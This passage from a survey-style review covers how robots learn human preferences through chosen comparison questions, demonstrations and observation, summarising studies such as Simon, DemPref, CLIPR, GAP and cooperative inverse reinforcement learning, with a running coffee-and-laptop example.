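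| B or B | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

Volume removal scores the four questions almost equally and ranks the useless one highest. Information gain gives zero to the choice between paths B and C, which both avoid the laptop, because L and N would answer it identically. It gives the highest score to the choice between D and C, which L and N would both find easy and would answer in opposite ways.

A robot shouldn't act out path D with real coffee, so Merker and colleagues showed their comparisons in simulation. A safety filter would have let a real arm perform the options, but people would then have seen only acceptable behaviour, and a reward function learned from such data tends to score bad behaviour too highly.

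The value of a question also depends on what the robot already knows. After watching L at a table with a laptop, a robot may be unable to tell L from T, who doesn't care about time. Both choose path B over path A equally often, so the robot would now learn nothing by asking about A and B. Asking about B and C, which was uninformative before, would now give about 0.04 bits of information, because L prefers the shorter path and T has no preference. The robot can choose questions that address what the demonstrations left open, but a person recording demonstrations can't know which questions will come later. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) therefore argues that comparisons should come after the robot has updated its belief from the demonstrations.

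### Testing the two rules

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the rules on simulated people in four tasks: an abstract control problem, driving near another car, tossing an object into baskets, and reaching among obstacles with an arm. For each task they prepared 500,000 possible questions and drew 100 random sets of true weights. They measured learning by alignment, which is 1 when the robot's weights point in the same direction as the true ones. The robot learned faster with information gain in all four tasks. The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers to the questions it chose this way, especially early on, though only slightly fewer than to random questions.

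They also tried a third answer, "About Equal". In their model, a person gives this answer more often when the two scores are close, and δ sets how large a difference must be for the person to notice it. With δ at 1, L would answer "About Equal" 22% of the time for paths A and B, and 46% of the time for two identical paths. Adding this option sped up learning under both rules and reduced wrong answers. It helped volume removal the most, since identical paths no longer get the top score. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports that information gain still converged faster.

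The simulated people answered using the same formula the robot used to interpret them, so the tests with real people matter more. Fifteen participants did the driving and tossing tasks in simulation, and 12 watched a real Fetch robot, a mobile base with one arm. Each participant ranked the features by importance, then answered 30 comparisons, 15 from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one.

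After each question, participants used a seven-point scale to rate how easy it was, and they rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs per person that participants couldn't tell apart. Information gain largely avoided such pairs, and the difference was significant in driving and tossing. At the end of those two tasks, participants compared two paths, each optimized for the weights learned with one of the two rules, and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

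Ranking the features beforehand may have made participants more consistent than people usually are. The study also had no group that answered random questions or gave demonstrations, so it shows that one way of choosing questions works better than another, but not how much choosing questions helps real people.

Information gain has its own weakness, and *Improving through Interaction* (2026) describes it. The robot is least sure of the answer when both options score the same under its best estimate, even if both are bad. A robot that is nearly certain of L's weights might offer path A against a detour with time 4 and closeness 0. Both score −4 for L, while path B scores −2. L would see two bad paths and conclude that the robot had learned nothing, just as its estimate was becoming accurate. *Improving through Interaction* proposes choosing questions whose options also get visibly better over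 time.

The calculation also gets harder with more complicated rewards. A weighted sum needs only a few numbers per candidate, but a neural network has thousands or more, and the robot must sample many plausible networks to estimate the gain. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents PreferenceEKF, which makes this sampling practical, so a robot can use the same rule with a neural-network reward.

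### Other kinds of question

Besides asking a person to choose between two paths, a robot can ask three other types of question, as *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) describes. In a label query, the robot performs the task and asks whether it did so correctly. In a demonstration query, it sets up a situation and asks the person to take over from there. In a feature query, it asks directly about one aspect of the task, such as whether the distance to the laptop matters.

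They first looked at what people ask. Twelve participants watched two videos of each of four tasks, such as moving a block as though shaking salt from it, then questioned the experimenter before trying the task themselves. They asked about 41 questions each. Of these, 82% were feature queries, 14% label queries and 4% demonstration queries. Most were yes-or-no questions, and many participants held up an object or acted out a movement as they asked.

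In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink. For each skill, Simon asked two questions of the same type.

| Type of query | In the coffee example | Time to ask | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Carries the cup along path A: "Was that right?" | 14.1 s | 3.3 s |
| Demonstration | Stops beside the laptop: "How do I go on from here?" | 7.4 s | 24.1 s |
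| Feature | "Does the distance to the laptop matter?" | 9.6 s | 7.2 s |

Thirteen of the 18 participants thought the feature queries were the smartest, and 10 thought the label queries were the easiest to answer, though the ease ranking wasn't statistically significant. A few people didn't understand the feature queries at first, and the average answer took 4.1 seconds when those people were excluded. The researchers scripted all the questions and always paired each type of query with the same skill, so the differences may partly reflect the wording and the skills.

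The types also differ in what an answer can reveal. If L says "no" to a label query about path A, the robot doesn't know which part of the trip was wrong. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest performing the task in short segments and asking after each one. The feature query about the laptop would give a full bit of information if L and N always answered truthfully, over three times as much as "path A or path B?". But someone whose weight on closeness is −1.1 would also say that the distance matters, so feature queries are good for finding out what a person cares about, and comparisons are better for finding out how much. Yes-or-no answers can also mislead. One participant answered yes when Simon asked about a way of pouring cereal, then explained in the questionnaire that it "would only work for a full box of cereal".

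### When to stop

Every question takes time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each one from its information gain. The robot asks the question with the highest net value and stops when that value is negative.

Suppose the robot can only ask "path A or path B?", L always answers "path B", and the robot stops asking when it expects to gain less than 0.10 bits from the next answer. It expects to gain 0.30 bits the first time, 0.23 the second, 0.11 the third and 0.04 the fourth. The robot therefore asks three times, after which it assigns a probability of 0.97 to L's weights.

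Bıyık and colleagues proved that this simple rule is optimal, even though it is based only on the next question. A series of questions is never expected to teach the robot more than the sum of what each would teach if asked now, because their answers partly overlap. So if no single question is worth asking, no series of questions is either.

The rule needs a cost in bits, and nobody knows how many bits ten seconds of L's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues set the cost by simulation. For each of 100 simulated people, they found the cost that would make the robot stop once its learning had levelled off. They then tried the average on 100 other simulated people, and the robot stopped close to the best point. They also tested a cost that varies between questions and is lower for pairs that differ mainly in one feature, on the grounds that such pairs are easier to interpret. Paths A and B would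 not get the lower cost, since they differ equally in time and closeness.

Another problem with information gain is that it counts every bit about the weights equally, including bits that would never change what the robot does. On the table with the laptop, a robot should take path B whether L's weight on closeness is −3 or −1.1. A question that distinguishes these two weights is useful only if the robot will later face a choice that depends on the difference.

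### Starting from a better belief

The robot scores questions using its current belief, so a mistaken belief can give a useful question a low score. Suppose L hurried through some demonstrations and paid no attention to the laptop, so the robot is now 97% sure that it is working for N. It would score "path A or path B?" at 0.03 bits instead of 0.30 and would probably ask about something else, even though the answer would correct its mistake.

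Merker and colleagues address this by editing the robot's belief before it asks anything. A test flags the features the person neglected, based on how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, classifies each feature as relevant or irrelevant to the task ten times, and the robot uses the majority label. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person taught well, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes the weights on irrelevant ones are near zero. The more often the language model labeled a feature irrelevant, the stronger this assumption is. The unmodified information-gain rule then picks questions about the neglected features. Their earlier method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, asked people for more demonstrations instead.

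The simulations used two scenes, the coffee scene and one with a stove, with one or two of the four relevant features neglected. The robot's score was the true reward of the paths it ranked highest. Averaged over all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the edited belief outperformed the standard starting point by 13.0% after 5 questions and by 11.3% after 10. The largest gap was 30.8%, after 4 questions in the stove scene. A version that corrected only the irrelevant features did better than the standard method but worse than the full one. Much of the benefit therefore came from discarding what the robot had wrongly learned about neglected features.

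The edit can also do harm. If the test flags a feature that the person had taught well, the robot throws away good information and starts out behind the standard method until the person's answers make up for the loss. Twelve people also answered ten of the robot's comparisons for each task in the coffee scene, and the robot again learned better with the edited belief (p = 0.003 without explanations). In that study the researchers told the robot which features were neglected, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when the robot has to find them itself. They also ran the learned rewards on a real arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a cat in it. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the standard method still took the knife closer to the cat than the new method did after ten questions.

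### Questions written by language models

Under any of these rules, a robot with no measure of closeness would never deliberately ask about laptops. Language models can loosen this restriction because they can write questions about anything relevant to a scene or request.

Some systems keep the loop but use a language model for parts of it. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024) uses one to model the distribution over possible preferences, which the system updates from both comparisons and spoken or written remarks. It looks for questions that are easy to answer as well as informative. In tests that included planning vehicle routes on real maps, it learned faster and helped people answer more accurately. *BED-LLM* (2025) uses information gain to choose questions in ordinary language. In one experiment, a language model tried to learn the film tastes of 200 invented people, each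 simulated by another model from a written profile. Choosing questions this way led to better film recommendations than prompting the model to ask good questions, as judged by a third model. The advantage was clearest when the questioner and the simulated person were different kinds of model.

CLIPR, the system in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026), chooses questions without this calculation. It starts with about ten example requests, such as "Get me something to drink with my sandwich", each with several acceptable responses. A language model looks for a difference between the responses that the person hasn't yet discussed, such as hot or cold, and asks about it. It keeps asking until it judges that it has enough information or reaches a limit, then summarizes the answers as short rules. One rule from the study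 was to avoid drinks with caffeine after lunch. A plain weighted sum of features would struggle to express that condition, but rules like this don't show how much the person would give up to have them followed.

CLIPR also asks questions while it is in use. If the person accepts far fewer of its latest batch of decisions than the running average, the language model assesses whether a gap in the rules is to blame and whether to ask about it. CLIPR adopts a revised rule only if the revised set of rules does at least as well as the current one on decisions the person has already judged. In a test of this safeguard, a simulated person gave deliberately misleading answers, and CLIPR accepted 2 of the 14 proposed revisions in one benchmark, 5 of 13 in another and 1 of 6 in the third.

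On those three benchmarks of household requests, CLIPR picked the preferred option 83%, 48% and 67% of the time, compared with 50%, 28% and 31% for language models given no information about the person. The best competing method on each benchmark scored 83%, 44% and 60%. A language model again simulated the people, using fixed profiles.

Thirty real participants then answered up to five open-ended questions and used CLIPR and two other methods on written kitchen scenarios. On scenarios like the ones it had learned from, CLIPR chose correctly 84.0% of the time. GATE, which also asks questions but works from the raw transcript of the answers, scored 69.5%, and CIPHER, which learns from people's corrections, scored 61.4%. On 41 less familiar scenarios, CLIPR scored 87.3%, GATE 85.3% and CIPHER 80.5%, and CLIPR's lead over GATE was not statistically significant. CLIPR and GATE differ in how they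 choose questions, how they store the answers and whether they ask more questions later, so the study doesn't show which of these differences produced the gap.

Neither test used a robot. CLIPR depends on the person accepting or rejecting every decision it makes, though in the simulated tests this feedback came automatically from the benchmark labels. CLIPR also assumes that the person's preferences stay the same while it is in use.

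## How do asking and watching compare with real people?

Researchers have rarely compared asking and watching fairly, by having the same people teach a robot both ways and then checking what it learned. Most studies with real people compare two ways of choosing questions, or compare a robot that learns with one that doesn't. An experiment from 2010 comes closest, but its robot was learning what counts as a "house", not what people value.

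### Teaching Simon with and without questions

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people each taught four concepts to Simon, the humanoid robot that asked people about pouring cereal two years later. They used paper pieces in four colours, three shapes and two sizes, and each concept was a rule about two pieces, one above the other. A house, for example, had a pink triangle on top and a square below, whatever the square's colour or the size of either piece. The teacher laid out two pieces and either told Simon whether they made a house or tested Simon by asking whether they did.

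Each person taught Simon in four ways:

- Simon never asked anything, so the teacher chose every example.
- Simon made a request after every example, such as replacing the bottom piece with a large pink circle.
- Simon made a request only after an example that taught it nothing, or once over 80% of the possible pairs had nothing left to teach it.
- Simon made a request only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

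To choose a request, Simon kept a list of the rules that fitted the examples so far and looked for a pair of pieces on which those rules disagreed most. After one example of a house, each of its six attributes (the colour, shape and size of both pieces) might or might not matter, which leaves 64 possible rules. Each question that changes one attribute halves the list, so six well-chosen questions would identify the right rule.

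A good teacher can be faster, because the teacher already knows the rule. A second house that differs from the first in all three irrelevant attributes cuts the list from 64 to 8. Three near misses, each with one relevant attribute wrong, then cut it to 1, for a total of four further examples instead of six. More generally, learning theorists have proved that an active learner can never learn faster than a passive learner with the best possible teacher. The case for asking therefore depends on how far real teachers fall short of the best one.

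In this experiment, when Simon never asked questions, only 6 of the 24 people taught it exactly the right rule, even though they could continue until they were satisfied. All three versions with questions did significantly better, with more accurate final rules, more people teaching the rule exactly, and fewer examples needed to reach it. Among the three, how often Simon asked made no significant difference to any of these results.

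People also misjudged how much Simon had learned. They tended to overestimate it when Simon never asked questions, which leads a teacher to stop too early. When Simon did ask, their estimates were closer but too low, and they kept teaching after it had finished learning. As a result, the sessions with questions were not significantly shorter.

Frequent questions did change how people felt about their own role. Participants rated who controlled the learning on a scale from 1 (the teacher completely) to 7 (Simon completely). The version with constant questions averaged 4.46, slightly toward Simon, and participants felt significantly less in control than in any other version. Some said they felt bombarded or sidelined, while one liked it because it was "really easy because I didn't have to think". But a teacher who has stopped thinking about what the robot knows won't come up with the second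 house that teaches it as much as three questions would.

Even so, people found Simon more intelligent and easier to teach when it asked questions. Given a choice between the two moderate versions, two-thirds preferred to decide when Simon could ask. Yet teachers answered a larger share of its questions when it asked constantly. Cakmak and colleagues suggest that teachers who had taken charge early were reluctant to hand control back. Another possible reason is that Simon could change only one piece at a time, so it sometimes had to ask a useless question before it could ask a useful one. This happened more often in the moderate versions, and some teachers noticed.

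The experiment favours asking, but everyone taught the version without questions first, so practice may have helped the other versions. Each version was also always paired with the same concept. Questions suited this task better than they would suit value learning, because someone who knows what a house is can answer every question correctly, whereas L may never have thought about how much time a laptop's safety is worth.

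### Demonstrations first, then questions

A robot can both watch and ask. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) presents DemPref, a system that forms a rough estimate of the person's weights from demonstrations, then refines it by asking for comparisons. In simulation, the robot learned as much from one demonstration followed by ten questions as it did from questions alone when it asked 30 in a driving task, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in reaching with an arm.

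More demonstrations did not always help. In the reaching task, the robot learned more slowly when it started with three demonstrations than with one. That task is harder to demonstrate, so the demonstrations were worse, and several poor ones made the robot more confident about the wrong weights.

Fifteen people then trained a real Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its arm low. Six of them had some robotics experience. Each person trained the robot twice, once with five demonstrations that they gave by steering the arm from a keyboard, and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Afterwards, they watched both trained versions of the robot do the task in a rearranged scene.

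Significant majorities thought the DemPref robot did the task better and would rather train a robot that way (p = 0.02 for each). Many robots that learned only from demonstrations didn't try to reach the goal. They had put too much weight on avoiding the block, which outweighed reaching the goal in a test scene where the block stood closer to the arm. The problem hadn't appeared before the researchers moved the block.

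Palan and colleagues had chosen the numbers of demonstrations and questions so that a simulated teacher would do about equally well with either system. The gap between the trained robots therefore probably came from the difference between simulated and real teachers. The real teachers struggled with the keyboard, and one said they had "a hard time controlling the robot". An easier way to demonstrate might have narrowed the gap. The study shows that adding questions to a demonstration works better than giving more demonstrations, but it doesn't show whether questions alone would, because no group only answered questions.

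People didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use, despite their trouble with the keyboard. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, so each participant spent about 11 minutes waiting for questions. One participant also found the comparison questions hard to understand.

Asking and watching complement each other because they fail in different ways. A demonstration picks out one path from an enormous number, so it can reveal a lot at once, but some of the information in a clumsy demonstration is false. Choosing between two paths gives at most one bit of information, but the person only has to watch and choose. People may also want a robot to behave differently than they do. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* cites a study in which people preferred an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they did. A car that learned only from watching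 them would drive too aggressively, however long it watched.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* also proves that a robot gains the most information by collecting demonstrations before it asks anything. To see why, suppose the robot in the coffee example thinks L, N and T equally likely, will see several trips past the laptop and can ask one question. T is the person who dislikes cups near laptops but doesn't care about time.

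If the robot asks first, the best of the four questions in the earlier table is whether the person prefers path D, which goes over the laptop, or path C, the very long detour. The answer gives 0.63 bits of information, because N would answer differently from L and T. But the trips would have ruled out N anyway. If the robot watches first, it can ask about paths B and C instead, which distinguishes L from T when the trips can't.

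The robot can't control the trips it watches, so it learns as much from them whether they come early or late. A question asked late can draw on everything the robot has seen. This argument for asking late assumes that questions don't affect demonstrations, but with real people they might. If the robot asked L about the laptop in the morning, L might carry the cup more carefully past it that afternoon.

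### Learning from a person's decisions during a task

Most demonstrations take place before the robot starts work, but Bhat and Shi studied a robot that learned while it worked with someone. They used the search task in which each building might hide a gunman. A drone estimated the danger at each of 40 buildings, and the robot recommended either waiting for the armoured robot or going straight in. After the person decided, the robot used Bayesian IRL to update its belief about how much weight the person gave to health, the same kind of update as for L's trips.

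The update had to allow for trust, because a trusting person's acceptances are weak evidence of what they value. At a trust level of 0.2, the two people in the earlier example would follow the advice 92% and 28% of the time, so an acceptance would distinguish them far better than it did at 0.8. A refusal is equally informative at any level of trust. As a robot earns trust in this model, it learns less from each acceptance and has to rely on refusals, which become rare.

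The researchers compared three versions of the robot. One never learned the person's weights and assumed they matched its own. Another learned the person's weights and used them to predict the person's trust and choices, but still based its recommendations on its own weights. The adaptive version learned the person's weights and adopted them. Each participant did one mission with each version, in varied order. All participants were students at the University of Michigan, 30 in the first experiment and 24 in the second.

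The two experiments differed in the robot's starting belief. In the first, the robot began with an informed belief about what people like the participants tended to want. Bhat and Shi got this belief by running the learning algorithm on data from an earlier study, and it leaned towards protecting health. In the second, the robot began with every weight equally likely.

| Starting belief | Version of the robot | Average trust (0 to 1) | Recommendations followed (of 40) | Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | Workload | Team performance |
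|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Never learned | 0.73 | 36.0 | 4.34 | 36.9 | 61.5 |
| Informed | Learned, kept its own weights | 0.71 | 35.3 | 4.10 | 34.5 | 60.3 |
| Informed | Learned and adopted | 0.72 | 36.0 | 3.70 | 39.0 | 55.8 |
| Uninformed | Never learned | 0.42 | 28.2 | 2.16 | 38.2 | 45.9 |
| Uninformed | Learned, kept its own weights | 0.45 | 28.7 | 2.38 | 39.8 | 49.1 |
| Uninformed | Learned and adopted | 0.65 | 35.6 | 3.58 | 31.1 | 51.6 |

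When the robot started with an informed belief, learning did not help. The only significant difference was that people intended to rely less on the adaptive robot than on the one that never learned. Bhat and Shi suggest that even small adjustments made the adaptive robot harder to predict.

When the robots started with an uninformed belief, people trusted the adaptive robot far more than the other two. They also followed its advice more often, felt less frustrated and thought they had performed better. But team performance did not differ significantly, even though the researchers scored it by each participant's own stated balance of health and time.

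Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) explain in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* why performance stayed the same. Participants could see the drone's estimate and how long each option would take, which was usually enough for them to decide without the robot. They made much the same choices with every version of the robot, but only the adaptive one learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway. Trust therefore rose because the robot agreed with people, and the results don't show that its advice improved their decisions.

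The human experiment in the 2024 chapter reports the same 24-person sample and the same figures as the second experiment of 2023, so it doesn't replicate the earlier result. The chapter does add a simulation of when a mismatch in values costs trust. In the simulation, going in unprotected when a gunman is there costs 10 units of health, and waiting costs 10 units of time. With a weight w on health and 1 − w on time, waiting is worthwhile when

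w × (chance of a gunman) > 1 − w

At w = 0.7, going straight in is the worse choice only if the chance of a gunman exceeds 43%. At w = 0.5, the chance would have to exceed 100%, so a robot with equal weights always recommends going in. Simulated people with a weight below 0.5 would also always go in, and they trusted this robot as much as the adaptive one. Those with higher weights lost trust in it, especially when gunmen were common, but kept their trust in the adaptive robot. When gunmen were rare, a mismatch in weights mattered little because going straight in usually turned out well.

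Shared values could also lead to low trust. This happened when the robot and the simulated person were both extremely cautious and gunmen were rare, because the robot kept recommending a wait and the building kept turning out to be empty. Bhat and colleagues conclude that partial alignment may sometimes work better than full alignment. That conclusion depends on a rule the researchers wrote for the simulated people, whose trust rose or fell according to whether the last recommendation had worked out, judged by their own weights. The simulation didn't test whether real people's trust follows this rule.

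The robot also assumed that a person's weights stay the same. Its update counted early choices as heavily as recent ones, so if someone started cautiously and then hurried as the 25-minute limit approached, the robot would infer a single average preference. Participants restated their preference before each mission, but the update did not allow for change during a mission. The coffee robot has the same weakness. If L takes path B ten times, then buys a spill-proof cup and starts behaving like N, it takes seven trips along path A before the robot rates N as more likely.

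Neither experiment included a robot that asked about the trade-off, although one question ("How many seconds would you wait to avoid a one-in-five chance of losing 5 points?") might have replaced observation over many buildings. The watching wasn't purely passive either, since participants rated their trust on a slider after every building, 120 times over the three missions. The clearest lesson is about starting beliefs. A robot that began with a good guess and never learned averaged 0.73 for trust, while an adaptive robot that began with no idea averaged 0.65. Different people took part in the two experiments, so this difference is only suggestive, and the good guess depended on the participants being similar to one another.

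### What questions cost, and what silence costs

Answering a robot's questions can be much less work than demonstrating a task. Merker and colleagues compared 12 people who answered the robot's comparison questions with 12 others who had guided the arm by hand in the team's earlier study. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for the comparisons and 31.7 for the demonstrations (p = 0.002). They found no evidence that the comparisons took more mental effort. Both groups were responding to requests, however, so the result compares two kinds of asking and doesn't show how asking compares with watching. Watching adds no work for L if the robot only observes L carrying coffee that L was going to carry anyway.

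Answering a robot's questions can tire people mentally in ways a short session doesn't reveal. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) cites an argument that active learners increase a teacher's mental effort by asking hard questions that keep changing the subject. It also notes that some preference-learning methods need hundreds or thousands of answers, far more than anyone would give while working.

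Better questions reduce the strain of answering. *CRED* (2026) describes a method that designs the scene for a comparison as well as choosing the paths. In its user study, people answered six comparisons per task and found this method's comparisons easier and less mentally demanding than the others. The researchers limited the study to three conditions to avoid tiring participants, which gives some idea of how few questions people will comfortably answer.

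An answer can also be wrong, or right about something the robot isn't measuring. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) had five volunteers compare pairs of clips of a robot's movements, with each clip's total score on screen to help with close calls. In the kind of pair the paper illustrates, most volunteers chose the lower-scoring clip, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. We can't tell from the answers alone whether the volunteers misled the robot or the score left out something people care about.

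The burden of a robot's questions is easy to see, because people sigh, complain or stop answering. A participant whose Simon asked constant questions knew exactly what was annoying them. A wrong inference from watching stays hidden until the robot acts on it. Eighteen of the 24 people who taught the silent Simon ended with a robot that hadn't learned the exact rule. The people who trained a Fetch robot by demonstration alone couldn't know until the block moved that the robot wouldn't reach.

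Researchers are therefore likely to underestimate the drawbacks of a robot that doesn't ask questions if they only ask people which robot they enjoyed. They also need to test what the robot learned in situations that differ from the training, as Palan and colleagues did. How many questions a robot should ask depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A robot that picks the wrong mug can pick another, so it hardly needs to ask, but one that carries hot coffee over a laptop should probably ask even if its questions annoy people.

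### People are not oracles

Researchers usually compare asking and watching first in simulation, with a simulated person who follows the same formula as the robot's model of people. In *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability*, Gombolay objects to this practice because it treats people as oracles whose data is correct apart from some random noise. He calls this simplified teacher a "spherical human", after the joke about a physicist who assumes a spherical cow, and he thinks the simplification is one reason robots that learn from people have stayed in the laboratory.

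His evidence points to problems with both asking and watching. People often can't accurately describe how they do a task, and experts may not follow rules that anyone could put into words. Watching is also less reliable because even experts perform a task imperfectly and in very different ways. Commercial pilots flew the same task so differently that researchers found it more practical to train a separate program for each pilot than to pool their data.

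Teachers also react to the robot. Some groups of people tend to blame themselves when a robot fails, and people judge their own teaching partly by what they think the robot thinks of them. Gombolay cites an experiment in which people who tried to correct a robot's mistakes by watching its attempts, without seeing how it worked, became worse teachers.

Gombolay still thinks robots can learn from people, provided the robot models how each person departs from the ideal. One of his group's methods, MIND MELD, learns how a person's corrections go wrong, for example by coming too late or overshooting, and adjusts for those errors in new tasks. Another separates what everyone doing a task wants from each person's own style, so a robot can learn the shared part from many people and needs less from each. A later version learned table-tennis strokes, and its behaviour matched people better than models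 built from one user's data alone.

These methods would help with the studies above. A calibrated robot might have recognized that Palan and colleagues' participants were struggling with a keyboard and didn't particularly like jerky paths. Bhat and Shi's informed starting belief is a simple version of learning from many people first. But calibration requires some tasks where the robot already knows what the person was trying to do. That is easy to arrange for a table-tennis stroke but harder for a trade-off between time and a laptop, where L's behaviour is the main evidence of what L wants.

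### Watch, ask or act

In the studies discussed so far, someone has already told the robot its task. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, consider household robots that get no instructions and have to work out what needs doing. They argue that giving a robot orders is itself a burden, and cite user studies in which people preferred a robot that learned their habits by observation to one they had to instruct constantly.

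This seems to conflict with the Simon experiment, where people preferred the robot that asked. But Simon's teachers had come to the laboratory to teach, whereas someone making breakfast is busy with another task.

Patel and Chernova distinguish three levels of initiative by what the robot knows. A reactive robot knows the person's goal and how the person will act. A collaborative robot knows the goal but has to infer how the person will go about it. At the highest level, the robot knows neither and has to use what it has seen before to predict what the person will want. They measure success by how much effort the robot saves the person compared with having no robot, so a wrong guess is worse than doing nothing because the person has to undo it.

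Their method, GAP, learns only by watching. A language model sorts a household's recorded activity into goals, such as having cereal for breakfast. GAP then learns the order in which the person usually moves things for each goal, predicts which goal comes next and fetches objects ahead of time if it is confident enough. It records which placements people accept and avoids repeating one they have just rejected. Its actions therefore work a little like questions, which the person answers by leaving an object where it is or putting it back.

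The researchers tested GAP in simulation, on three virtual households. Earlier methods had scored well against recordings, in which the person carries on regardless of what the robot does. The researchers instead had a language model play the person and accept, undo or redirect what the robot did. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the scores of two earlier methods fell from 0.63 and 0.68 to 0.22 and 0.002, respectively. With one of them, the person had to take 160% more actions than usual. These robots' actions changed the household they were learning from, and their mistakes fed into their next round of training. GAP saved 17.7% of the person's actions, while a robot that knew the future saved 44.4%.

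No real people took part, and the simulated person's goals barely changed in response to the robot, so these figures are weak evidence of how a family would react. They are better evidence that a method can predict a person well and still help them poorly.

GAP can watch or act, but it has no way to ask. Patel and Chernova mention asking people to resolve uncertainty as something a fuller system would include, and their way of counting effort can be extended to show when it would help. Suppose a correct action saves the person one move, a wrong one costs them one, and a yes-or-no question costs a fifth of a move. If the robot's guess has a probability p of being right, the expected savings are:

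- watch: 0
- ask, then act only on a yes: p − 0.2
- act: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The robot should watch when the probability p that its guess is right is below 0.2, ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act without asking when p is above 0.8. When GAP tried to help with what the simulated person was currently doing, it was right 62% of the time. At that rate, acting without asking saves 0.24 moves on average, and asking first saves 0.42.

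Whether the robot should ask depends on how disruptive the question is and how much harm a mistake would do. If the person is on the phone and a question carries a penalty of half a move, asking is never the best choice, and the robot should act when p is above 0.5 and otherwise leave things alone. But if a wrong action carries a penalty of five moves, because someone has to mop up the coffee, the robot should ask whenever p is between 0.5 and 0.9, even with the person on the phone. These sums leave out what the robot learns from the answer, which would improve its guesses the next morning and so give it more reason to ask early on.

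## What changes when the person knows the robot is learning?

Most of the people in the examples so far have acted as though nobody were watching. L carries coffee across the table because L wants coffee, and the robot infers what it can from that. Someone who knows that a robot is learning from them may act to teach it, and then the robot can learn more from the same action.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that needs to know whether it may walk on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is fine. If the grass is allowed, a person who is simply going somewhere takes the grass or the pavement equally often. If the grass is forbidden, they always take the pavement. A robot that starts with even odds and sees the person on the pavement should be two-thirds sure that the grass is forbidden. A person who wanted to teach the robot would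 walk on the grass whenever it was allowed. If the robot knows that the person is teaching and sees them on the pavement, it can be certain that the grass is forbidden.

People do change their behaviour in this way. Milli and Dragan used data from 60 people whom Mark Ho and colleagues had recruited online in 2016 to cross a grid of coloured tiles. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and each of three colours was either safe or took away 2 points a tile. In half the conditions, people earned points only for their own moves. In the other half, they also earned the points of a learner who would study their route and then cross a different grid. These teachers were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles several times, which gained them nothing on their own grid. They thought the learner was another person, so the data don't show that people would do the same for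 a robot.

### One reward, two players

Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning (CIRL), the 2016 game that formalizes value alignment, allows for this kind of teaching. The game begins with a random draw of a starting scene and a set of reward weights. The person and the robot both know how likely each set was, but only the person sees which one was drawn. At every step, both look at the scene, choose an action, and see what the other did. They receive the same reward, which depends on the person's weights.

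In the game, the robot's goal is always to get the person a good score, and it gets better at this as it learns what scores well. It doesn't adopt the person's wants as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot watching people in the morning could learn that they want coffee, but nobody wants a robot that wants coffee itself. The person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, because a better-informed robot gets a higher score for both of them, though neither teaching nor learning is written into the rules.

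Ordinary IRL assumes that the person acts as well as possible for themselves, as if no robot existed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example to prove that this is not always the best way to teach. The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees this and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The person's values are a weight on paperclips and a weight on staples, which add up to one.

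Suppose the weight on paperclips is 0.49. Staples are worth slightly more, so a person acting alone would make two staples. The robot could then infer only that the weight on paperclips is below 0.5, and its best guess would be 0.25.

| The person makes | The person's items are worth | The robot's best guess at the paperclip weight | The robot makes | The robot's items are worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
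| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's. For any weight θ below 0.5, making staples leads to a total of 92 × (1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51. The person should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.55). Someone acting alone would have no reason to make one of each unless θ was exactly 0.5.

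The same thing happened on a larger scale in a simulation. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of each game, and the robot then moved by itself using what it had learned. A person acting alone went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that spot was. A person who was teaching visited both of the good areas. Over 500 random sets of weights, robots that learned from teaching lost significantly less reward (p < 0.0001). The simulated teacher knew exactly which learning method the robot used, which real teachers rarely do.

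Robots learned best when they expected these teachers to be fairly careful but not perfect. A robot that expects perfection can't tell apart sets of weights that share the same best path, so the teacher can't show it which set is right.

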